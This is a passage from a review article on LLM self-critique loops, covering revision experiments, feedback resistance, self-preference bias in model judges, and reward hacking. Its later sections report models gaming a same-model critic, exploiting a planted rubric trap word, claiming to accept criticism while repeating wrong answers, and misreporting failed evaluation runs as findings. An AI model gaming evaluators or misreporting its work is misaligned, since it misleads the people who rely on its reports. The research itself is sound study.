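| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% → 15.6% | 28.3% → 43.3% | 40.6% → 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.2% → 5.8% | 17.7% → 27.1% | 28.1% → 28.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |
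| Average of all 19 | 2.3% → 42.2% | 33.0% → 47.3% | 63.0% → 77.1% | 55.5% |

Final scores on combined rules were high largely because the first drafts were already good. Revision raised Claude Opus 5's score on these rules by only 0.7 points. Almost no first draft met the exact length requirement, so nearly all of the final score on that requirement came from revision.

Once revision began, many models had the most trouble with required words and positions, probably because these rules interfere with one another. If the fifth word must be "kettle" and the twelfth must be "lid", adding a word at the start moves both out of place. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to act as an assistant, completed 88.3% of the tasks that only required certain words to appear, but none of those that specified word positions or sentence endings.

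Being good at one kind of revision doesn't make a model good at another. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.1 points higher than Qwen3.7 Plus on exact length but 22.5 points lower on required words and positions.

Like a loop with an answer key, this one never revises a compliant draft, so a steady repair rate would take compliance towards 100%. The scores after each round show what happened instead. These are the implied repair rates on the length tasks:

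| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 45% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama, the rate rose at first, probably because the early edits left smaller corrections to make. Qwen3 14B's rate fell almost to zero, and its compliance stalled at 15.6%.

More rounds would have fixed few of the failed runs. The team took 144 of them, from six of the smaller models, and allowed up to 32 revisions. Twelve succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 ran out of context before finishing.

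### How a model responds to "remove 12 words"

Suppose a draft has 112 words and the target is 100. The checker reports that the text needs a change of −12. The revision could go wrong in several ways:

| Revised length | Actual change | Remaining error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | −5 | 7 too many | Under-correction |
| 94 | −18 | 6 too few | Over-correction |
| 85 | −27 | 15 too few | Over-correction that increases the error |
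| 112 | 0 | 12 too many | No change in length |
| 100 | −12 | None | Exact correction |

The model may rewrite the text without changing its length. For example, it might replace "a loose lid" with "a faulty lid", which brings the text no closer to the target length.

To measure these responses, the Shenzhen team gave ten models the same texts and varied only the target. Each report required the model to add or cut 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. Each model behaved consistently, with its typical response on 24 texts closely resembling its response on 48 others.

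Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words when it had to cut and add too few when it had to expand. The results for two 8-billion-parameter models, before and after assistant training, show how much that training changes the response:

| Model | Changed length in the right direction | Left length unchanged | Increased the error |
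|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 30.7% | 46.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 90.1% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 39.1% | 35.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 47.4% | 49.8% | 14.2% |

The columns overlap because an edit can go in the right direction and overshoot. Training made Llama change the length much more often. It made Qwen edit more conservatively, so Qwen did less damage but left the length unchanged about half the time.

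Llama's edits increased the error more often than Qwen's, yet Llama finished with 79.4% compliance on the length tasks and Qwen3 8B with 9.6%. In this loop, a bad edit uses up only one round, because the checker reports the new error and the model can try again. An edit that changes nothing also uses up a round and leaves the error unchanged, so caution helps less here than it would without a checker.

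Revisions can also fail when a model's typical edit is about the right size. Gemma 2 9B's median change was close to the requested one, whether it had to add or cut words, but it finished at only 29.6%. An exact word count allows no error, so edits that are right on average can still miss by a few words nearly every time.

Qwen3 8B's edits went in the right direction less than half the time, even though its internal activity contained information about the change it needed to make. The team trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity just before the models began to write. From Qwen3 8B's activity, a classifier could tell whether the draft was too long or too short 88.0% of the time, and whether the report asked for a change of 2 words or 10 words 80.7% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence that the model understood the report, because the report had stated the direction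 outright. It also doesn't show that the model used the information when it wrote.

### The same draft, different revisers

Some models might simply start with drafts that are easier to fix. The team tested this on 240 length tasks by having Llama 3.1 8B and three models of similar or somewhat larger size revise identical drafts. Llama reached 76.2% on its own drafts. The others compare as follows:

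| Other model | Other model, revising Llama's drafts | Other model, revising its own drafts | Llama, revising the other model's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1% | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.8% | 25.4% | 81.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 12.9% | 8.3% | 85.4% |

When the models revised the same draft, Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 points. It also scored higher when revising the other models' drafts than its own, though those differences could be due to chance. The quality of the first draft therefore can't explain the gap.

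The way a developer presents the task can explain some of these failures. Each model received its prompts in its own chat format, the arrangement of markers that it learned during training. When the team used a plain-text format instead, Llama's final compliance on the length tasks fell from 79.0% to 47.7%. The wording of the violation report also mattered. On 60 tasks, Llama scored 65.0%, 76.7% and 83.3% with three different wordings. It beat Gemma and Qwen3 14B with all three, but measurements of a model's ability to revise still depend partly on the prompt.

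### Repeating a rejected answer

In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. It did so in 84.8% of failures on exact length, 78.7% on required words and positions, and 90.2% on combined rules. Often the model had settled on one text. The last three drafts were identical in about half of the failed runs on required words and positions, and in 71% of those on combined rules. In some other runs, the model alternated between two, three or four versions.

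The revisions may have failed partly because the smaller models ran at a temperature of zero, without any randomness. If a model returns the same draft, the checker returns the same report, and the model's next attempt starts from a longer but otherwise similar context. But adding randomness didn't help much. On the 60 tasks, Llama averaged 83.9% with random sampling, up from 83.3% without it. Gemma averaged 38.9%, up from 36.7%, and Qwen3 14B averaged 13.3%, down from 18.3%.

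Repetition is a warning sign that a run may not recover. Among 6,274 length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, the team compared those that had repeated themselves throughout with those that never had. After adjustment for the current error, the model and other factors, the repeating runs' odds of success in the remaining revisions were 4.7% of the odds for runs without repeats. If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of recovering, a similar run with constant repeats would have about a 4.5% chance.

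Preventing repetition doesn't necessarily prevent failure. In a crude intervention, the team replaced the last 11 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers with the corresponding layers from before its assistant training. The share of runs with repeated drafts fell by 38.5 percentage points, but final compliance also fell, from 32.5% to 9.6%. The altered model's drafts were more varied but further from the target.

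A model can also reword its answer while keeping the fault. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a case in which the feedback was that the model should have declined an off-topic question. Each new attempt still answered the question and changed only the recommended way to earn money from painting, from live events to pet portraits to commissions. A test for identical text would count all of these drafts as new.

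Other revisions in *Seq@K* addressed all the feedback and still failed because they broke a criterion that the previous attempt had satisfied. The checker in the Shenzhen experiment would report such a violation in the next round, but a loop that checks only whether the reported faults are gone would accept the answer.

### Deleting the earlier dialogue

By the fourth or fifth round, the context contains several rejected drafts, and the model may be copying them. The Shenzhen team tested this by taking runs that had started to repeat and continuing each one twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the checker's latest report. Both continuations had the same number of revisions left.

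For exact-length requirements, deleting the dialogue raised the chance that the next draft would be a new text by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. More of the edits also went in the right direction. But final compliance rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. Llama's gain was nine extra successes in 83 runs, which could be due to chance.

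A smaller test with GLM, on 60 runs from the other two families, varied how much of the dialogue remained:

| Dialogue kept | Next draft is new | Final compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 0% |
| Last two drafts and reports | 25.0% | 0% |
| Last draft and report | 51.7% | 3.3% |
| Current draft and report only | 66.7% | 5.0% |

Across 868 runs by Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 14B and Falcon-H1 7B, deleting the dialogue changed the share of new drafts by −60.6 to +36.0 points, depending on the model and the task. Final compliance changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points in every group except one, which had only 11 runs.

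Some of the negative effects occur because, when a model's first revision repeats its first draft, deleting the dialogue recreates the prompt that produced the repeat. In 199 of the 209 such runs, the model repeated itself again. Excluding these runs changed Qwen's result on tasks with sentence-length limits from −31.7 to +13.0 points. A developer who clears the context after a repeat should also change something else, such as the wording of the request.

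These experiments cleared the reviser's context but kept the checker's report, so they don't test whether a model in a fresh session would find more violations.

### Resistance to feedback on questions of fact and reasoning

A model may have reasons to keep its answer to a factual question, though it has no good reason to dispute a word count. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use good feedback on factual questions. One model attempted a problem. A second model, which had the correct answer and a worked solution where one existed, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. A filter removed the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The first model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt, for up to ten iterations.

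They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, on mathematics, science, trivia and general knowledge. Feedback helped a great deal, and explanations from a stronger model helped more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. But accuracy levelled off below what full use of the feedback should have allowed. The questions that Llama 3.3 got right less than 10% of the time by itself show both effects:

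| Test | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.4% | 81.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 4.1% | 75.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 8.6% | 69.6% |

Each GPQA question has only four options, so a model that never chose a rejected option twice would reach the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it ignored the explanations. The GPQA failures must therefore consist largely of repeated wrong choices, much like the repeated drafts in the length tasks.

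OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved by cause of failure, and human annotators agreed with its classifications on 96% of a sample. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the failures to resistance to feedback, depending on the test and the version of Claude. On MMLU-Pro, it attributed 28.0% of the failures to poor feedback when Claude didn't use extended thinking and 30.8% when it did.

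A few cases of resistance to feedback may be justified. One question in *Feedback Friction* is which crop began the agricultural changes known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat, received feedback that this was wrong, and repeated the answer. Wheat is a reasonable answer, since Norman Borlaug's work on it in Mexico came before the new rice varieties of the 1960s. An experiment that treats the answer key as the truth will count a justified refusal to revise as a failure.

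Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of this resistance and found that a topic's popularity, a rough guide to how often it appeared in training, didn't predict it. Difficulty didn't predict it either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication. The three Llama models also failed on largely different questions. All three failed on only two of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, so the questions can't be the main cause.

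Confidence looked like a more promising explanation. It was estimated by sampling 50 answers to each question and measuring how much they varied in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Feedback brought almost no improvement where the answers hardly varied, but removed 40% to 80% of the errors where they varied most.

However, the link between confidence and resistance to correction is partly built into the measure. The 50 samples came from a prompt that already contained the previous answer and the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading a correction is already resisting it, so low variation is as much a description of the resistance as an explanation for it. Jiang and colleagues also tried a measure taken before any feedback, based on the probability the model gave to each word of its first answer, but it predicted improvement poorly. The claim that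 confident models resist correction is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main result suggests.

Asking the models didn't help predict their behaviour. They said they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time, and more than 96% of the time they said they would update their view. In one geometry problem, Llama 4 Scout correctly restated why its answer of 1/4 was wrong, announced a new approach and answered 1/4 again, when the correct answer was 1/2. Developers should therefore judge a revision by the new answer and disregard any claim by the model to have accepted the criticism.

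Raising the temperature with each attempt made answers more varied but barely more accurate. It worked better to generate 25 answers, discard any that the feedback had already rejected and pick one of the rest, but accuracy still fell short of the target. For guidelines, a similar filter could discard drafts that repeat an earlier violation, if a reliable checker can identify them.

### What the near-perfect scores depend on

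GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 now have little trouble revising text to follow rules like those in the Shenzhen tests. Together with Claude Opus 4.1's guided revisions on RefineBench, this suggests that strong models can usually fix problems that someone else has correctly identified.

In a self-critique loop, the model has to find its own violations. In the Shenzhen team's test, a checker counted the words and worked out the correction, so GPT-5.6 Sol never had to notice that a draft was 12 words too long. Its first drafts met the exact-length rules only 5.2% of the time. If the model had miscounted a 112-word draft as 109 words, it would have told itself to remove 9 words to reach the required 100, and following that instruction exactly would have left 103. The team didn't test a version in which the models wrote their own reports, so the 99.8% average doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol would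 do without the checker.

The scores also depend on checking again after every revision. With one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 32.4% on exact length and Claude Opus 5 reached 42.4%. They needed four revisions to pass 90%. If a developer runs a word counter once, gives the model the result and accepts the next draft, that draft will probably have the wrong length, even with the best models in the test.

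Finally, the checker tests only the rules it contains. A text can have exactly 100 words and all the required phrases and still be a bad answer. The Shenzhen team tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, whose final score on exact length was 88.1%. When they also required that an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences not rise, the score dropped to 42.1%. Such measures are noisy, and the team published this comparison only for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3.7 Plus. Still, a loop that revises toward an exact word count can add or cut sentences at the expense of sense, and a word counter would not detect the damage.

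## Does self-review reinforce the model's own errors?

If only the model that wrote a draft reviews it, the model may make the same mistakes in reviewing as it made in writing.

A model may miss its own errors because it is more lenient with its own work. It would report a 34-word kettle notice as too long if someone else had written it, but approves the same notice as its own. It may also misread a rule. If the shop's ban on "guarantee" is meant to cover "guaranteed" too, but the model applies it only to the exact word, it will approve "guaranteed" in any notice, whoever wrote it. Revision can also drift towards whatever the critic rewards. If the critic gives higher marks to apologetic notices, each round may add another apology, which raises the marks without improving the notice.

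Only leniency depends on who wrote the text. Comparing a model's verdicts on its own work with its verdicts on other work can reveal leniency, but a misreading may look like leniency in the results.

### Two measures of self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias with two statistics. Both use the difference *x* between the score that a model gives its own text and the text's true score. Bias is the average of these differences. Distance skewness measures how lopsided they are:

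1 − Σ|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / Σ|*xᵢ* + *xⱼ*|

The sums cover every pair of texts, including each text paired with itself. The second measure is useful because a few large underestimates can hide many small overestimates in the average:

| Differences for four texts | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| +2, +2, +2, −6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 1 |

They ran self-critique loops of up to ten rounds with six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. The tasks were translation into English from four less common languages, mathematics problems, and the constrained writing that Madaan and colleagues had used, in which a text must include about 30 given concepts. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

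Translations started from a perfect score of 0 and lost 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to −25. For most translations, an automatic comparison with a reference translation stood in for the true score. As a check, a graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba:

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before revision | Skewness after ten rounds |
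|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. One source sentence was about 4-month-old mice that had recovered from diabetes, which GPT-4 translated as four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but did not correct the mistranslation. GPT-4's own score for the sentence rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

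Results were better for constrained writing, but they show that self-bias can grow while answers improve. A text counted as correct only if it contained all the concepts, so the true score measured joint compliance. Bias was the share of texts wrongly approved minus the share wrongly rejected. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that were complete rose from about 2% at first to 20% by about the fifth round, but then bias increased sharply and progress stalled. Xu and colleagues explain that a critic easily notices when many concepts are missing but struggles to find the last few.

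Some of the growth would occur even if the critic had no favouritism. The loop keeps only revisions with higher scores, so it selects versions that the critic happens to overrate. Suppose ten revisions leave the quality of a translation unchanged, and the critic's errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the penalty for one major error. The highest score among the original and its ten revisions will still be about 8 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had models pick the best of several fresh translations. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.75 with one translation and 20.9 when it picked from 32. If a developer then trains the model on its picks, the model can learn these errors.

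Selection can't explain why the models overrated their first drafts, but leniency toward their own work may not be the reason either. A model that can't translate a Yoruba word will miss a mistranslation of it, whoever made the error. A better test of leniency used 100 translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini initially scored these too low. Each model then paraphrased the translations in its own style, which lowered their quality, but the models rated the paraphrases as improvements.

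### Do models favour text because they wrote it?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models can recognise their own writing and whether this leads them to prefer it. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models also tended to rate their own summaries as better, especially when the other summary was by a person.

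After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, though the researchers say this correlation doesn't prove cause. Swapping the labels on summaries gave more direct evidence. On one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the other author's summary when it was falsely labelled as their own. The labels had no clear effect on these two models with the other collection, or on Llama 2 with either collection.

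The models' preferences in these tests were also unstable. When Panickssery and colleagues reversed the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

In a self-critique loop, a model usually judges whether one answer follows certain rules, rather than choosing between two authors. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied that situation with 12 models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Using only cases where a program found that an answer had broken a rule, they calculated how often each model wrongly judged that the answer had followed it. They then divided each model's false-approval rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means that the model approves its own violations more readily than those of unrelated models.

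They used IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems in which each hidden test of a program counted as a rule. These are five of the 12 models, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Ratio on IFEval | Ratio on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) |
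| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. The effects were also modest. A model that misses half of the violations in other models' answers would miss 54% of those in its own at a ratio of 1.08 and 65% at a ratio of 1.30.

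GPT-5's ratio of 20 on programming looks alarming, but I would be wrong to read it as pure favouritism.

 

GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall. Its own programs mostly fail tests that it did not foresee while programming, so it is likely to overlook them again as a judge. Weaker models also fail tests that GPT-5 can easily assess. The ratio therefore reflects both leniency and misreadings that GPT-5 repeats as a judge. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but such controls can't remove the effect of a misunderstanding specific to one model.

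Results were mixed for rules that need judgement. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with 48,562 human-written rules, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points compared with a panel of models. Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own answers than on others', with a ratio of 0.71. Self-preference was stronger for rules about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for rules that describe something to avoid.

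Their IFEval results also show slightly higher self-preference when the judge checked rules one at a time than when it saw them all together. This is a small drawback of separate checks, which had improved GPT-4 Turbo's detection of violations in tests by Ferraz and colleagues.

It isn't clear that more capable models judge other authors' work more fairly. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the largest Llama 2 model's bias levelled off after five rounds, while the two smaller models' bias kept growing. But Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval either.

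Current models still produce work that a good critic should send back. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. A model that preferred its own output to better work by people would be failing more seriously than one that chose its own summary over an equally good one. But a comparison with human work alone couldn't show whether the model prefers its own text or machine-written text in general.

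### Accepting a fix that a program has verified

Even a model that overrates its drafts might accept a good correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with four mid-tier models. The models answered IFEval prompts, sometimes with an instruction to rush so that more drafts would break a rule. The IFEval checker identified the non-compliant drafts and verified that one small edit to each fixed a broken rule without breaking another.

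The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation where the draft was unattributed. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit. Each made the decision three times.

| Author of the draft | Fresh model rejected the fix | Author rejected the fix | Author minus fresh model, in points (95% interval) | Drafts |
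|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.8% | 13.7% | +4.9 (−4.9 to +14.7) | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 15.8% | 17.5% | +1.8 (−17.5 to +19.3) | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.8% | 15.8% | −14.0 (−29.8 to 0.0) | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.6% | 15.4% | −28.2 (−53.8 to −7.7) | 13 |
| All | 20.4% | 15.3% | −5.1 (−12.9 to +2.7) | 85 |

Models that had written the drafts rejected slightly fewer fixes overall than fresh models did, though the interval for the difference includes zero. If they were defending their own work, they would have rejected more. Two smaller pilots also found almost no difference. In one, models accepted 44.3% of fixes when the draft was described as their own and 43.5% when it was described as another AI's. The other compared the drafts' actual authors with fresh models on 27 drafts, and both accepted 84.0% of fixes.

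This result is compatible with self-preference in judgements of quality. No fixed standard determines which of two summaries is better, so a familiar style can influence the choice. An edit that adds a missing keyword can be checked against the user's request. It also leaves most of the draft intact, so the model isn't choosing between its own work and someone else's. Most importantly, someone else has already found the violation and written the fix. The experiment tests whether a model accepts a correction, while a self-critique loop also depends on whether the model would propose one.

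The overall gap is less informative than it looks because the fresh models differed in strictness. Author models rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of fixes in every family, while fresh models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Leaving out the 13 Llama drafts would shrink the gap from −5.1 points to about −0.9. A better design would have every other family judge each draft.

Guey and Bougault estimate that their sample could have missed effects smaller than about 13 points. They also excluded most rules about counts, because no small edit fixes them cleanly, and they didn't test frontier models or rules about style. Every edit in the main test was good, so a model that accepted any edit would have looked unbiased. A low rejection rate therefore doesn't show good judgement.

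When authors did reject a fix, they nearly always cited a flaw in the edit. GPT-4o mini classified 38 of the 39 rejections this way and the other as a preference for the original. These explanations may be unreliable, because models in the *Feedback Friction* experiments often claimed to accept criticism and then repeated their answer. Still, some objections were sensible. One author objected that an edit added a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the IFEval checker doesn't examine.

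### When the draft and the critique share a misreading

Suppose 10% of a model's drafts violate a guideline, and the model repairs every violation it finds and never damages a compliant draft. If it misses 20% of the violations when it critiques its drafts, 2% of its answers remain non-compliant. If it misses 80%, 8% remain non-compliant, so the review barely helps even though revision works perfectly.

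The effectiveness of self-review depends on how often the model misses its own violations, which can be much more often than it misses violations in other texts. For example, half of its violations might be slips, such as using a word it knows is banned, and the other half might come from misreading a rule. If the critique misses 20% of the slips and all of the misreadings, it misses 60% of the violations overall and leaves 6% of answers non-compliant.

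Repeating the critique fixes the slips but not the misreadings:

| Critiques of every answer | Every violation has an independent 20% chance of escaping each critique | Half the violations are misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% non-compliant | 6% non-compliant |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

A developer who tested this critic on a random set of faulty texts might measure a miss rate near 20% and expect the results in the middle column. To get the right miss rate, the developer has to test the critic on violations that the same model produced.

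Models also misread results in open-ended work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If Astra accepted this interpretation when critiquing its report, it could check every percentage and still miss the mistake.

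With a guideline, clarifying the rule may fix the problem. If the shop changes its ban to cover "guarantee" and any word formed from it, the rule's scope is explicit both when the model drafts and when it reviews.

### Can review add to what the model already knows?

Some people argue that a model can't learn anything from its own critique, because the critic has no knowledge that the writer lacked. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, gives a mathematical version of this argument. Let *G* be the answer, *T* whether it is correct and *S* the critic's score. *Z* stands for the model's blind spots, the kinds of problem on which it regularly fails. If *S* reveals nothing more about *T* once *G* and *Z* are known, then

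*I*(*T*; *S* | *G*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *Z* | *G*)

For someone who already has the answer, the critic's score can't give more information about correctness than the blind spots do. The same limit applies to any number of critiques, so someone who treats five approvals as five independent confirmations will become more confident without having better evidence.

Brilliant also calculates that if a critic approves a share *m* of wrong answers, its approval can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/*m*. Approval from a lenient critic is therefore weak evidence that an answer follows the guidelines. In the example with 10% violations, the odds of compliance start at 9 to 1. Approval by the critic that misses 80% of violations can raise them to at most 11.25 to 1, while approval by the one that misses 20% can raise them to as much as 45 to 1.

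The limit on information is less useful because it rests on a strong assumption. In the example with slips and misreadings, the critic misses every misreading but catches 80% of slips. The assumption is false for that critic, because its verdict helps identify slips even for someone who already knows which rules the model misreads. Brilliant presents the results as conditional and doesn't claim that all self-evaluation fails.

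A deeper problem is that conditional mutual information ignores the computation needed to reach a conclusion. The text of a kettle notice determines whether it has at most 30 words. Once the notice and the rule are given, *T* is fixed, so *I*(*T*; *S* | *G*) is zero for every critic, including a perfect word counter. The word counter is still useful because it does a calculation that the writer may have skipped.

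A model's review can be useful for the same reason. The gains Stav and colleagues measured on logical formulas required no new facts, because the first prompt already contained the whole formula.

GPT-4 could correct even the translation about diabetic rats when it was given external feedback. In another run, Xu and colleagues gave it feedback from a tool that could compare its draft with the reference translation. The tool reported the location, type and severity of each error, but no corrections. GPT-4 changed the rats to mice in its first revision and gave their age as four months in its second, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. A lack of knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 hadn't fixed these errors after its own critique. In a related failure, called the self-correction blind spot, models miss errors in their own answers that they can correct in other text.

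The argument about missing knowledge is strongest when neither the context nor the model's training contains the answer. For example, more computation can't determine whether a shop owner wants to ban the word "guaranteed" if nothing the model has seen settles that question.

### Revising towards the critic

A critic's mistakes can do more damage when the model keeps revising to raise the critic's score. The score may improve while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. The term comes mainly from work on training, but Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that reward hacking can also happen within one conversation, without any training.

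The researchers started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model acted as judge, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Another copy of the same model acted as author and rewrote the essay. Both had the same written rubric, and the loop ran for five rounds. The researchers tried four versions, in which the judge and the author each saw either one or three earlier rounds. This produced 92 series of essays each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

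Three human annotators then scored each essay with the same rubric. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay. A second judge, which used the same model as the first but was given only one essay at a time, also scored the essays.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Human and model scores rose together only for grammar and punctuation, the rubric item closest to an exact rule. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined. With GPT-4, the judge also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for the later essays rose.

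Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But their second judge was also the same model, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, which is evidence that sharing a model isn't the full explanation. The conversation must also have contributed. A judge that can see its earlier advice may give the author credit for following it, even if the essay hasn't improved.

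The tests of shared context only partly support this explanation. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. But each version of the test had only 23 series of essays, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

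Revising a reply to satisfy a critic can also harm qualities that the critic doesn't score. Pan and colleagues describe separate research in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. Similarly, if a critique based on a shop's guideline checks only whether a reply is helpful and friendly, successive revisions could promise customers more than the shop can deliver.

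Exact rules leave less room for this. Once a notice meets a 30-word limit, the rule no longer justifies further cuts. A rule requiring a calm tone has no such end point, and a critic that gives marks out of ten can always recommend another revision.

### Repairing the rubric

In the essay experiment, the judge applied a reasonable rubric badly. A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) planted such a flaw and then asked models to repair the rubric.

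The tasks were creative writing, such as a film review, and each prompt included a detailed rubric. Gallego added a line of code under which any text containing an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant", would receive the maximum score. The model wrote a response and explained how it met the rubric. It then rewrote the rubric and used the new version to redo the original task.

| Model | First response used the trap word | After a direct instruction not to exploit the rubric | After rewriting the rubric |
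|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

Each row covers 48 tasks. On average, use of the trap word fell from 59% to 3.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the texts against the original rubric without the trap. The average score rose for four models and stayed the same for Mistral Small.

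Gallego ran a smaller test with coding agents, which read their instructions from a configuration file. The file contained a planted note that an internal test rewarded texts ending with a question to the user. On their first attempts, OpenAI's o3 complied in five of eight tasks (63%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in six of eight (75%). Neither complied after rewriting the file.

It is debatable whether the models were exploiting the rubric. The prompt for the writing tasks included an instruction to maximise the score, and the rubric gave full marks for using the trap word. A model that included the word was following its instructions, even if Gallego meant that line of the rubric as a trap.

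The repair was also easier than a real one would be, and Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler than a planted word. In Gallego's example, the planted line was labelled as internal and not for release, and the model had to produce a rubric for other models to use. The model could have left the line out for confidentiality, without recognising it as a flaw. Gallego also didn't test a rewrite without the critique, so the experiment doesn't show that the critique helped.

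A model that can rewrite the guideline can remove good rules as well as bad ones. In the pharmacy task from HANDBOOK.md, the laboratory result was one day older than the handbook allowed. A model rewriting the handbook might decide that limit is needlessly strict and relax it, and the agent's request would then comply with the new handbook while still breaking the pharmacy's actual rule. A company that uses this method should therefore have the person responsible for the guideline approve every change before the model writes another answer.

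## Do more rounds, a fresh session or a second model help?

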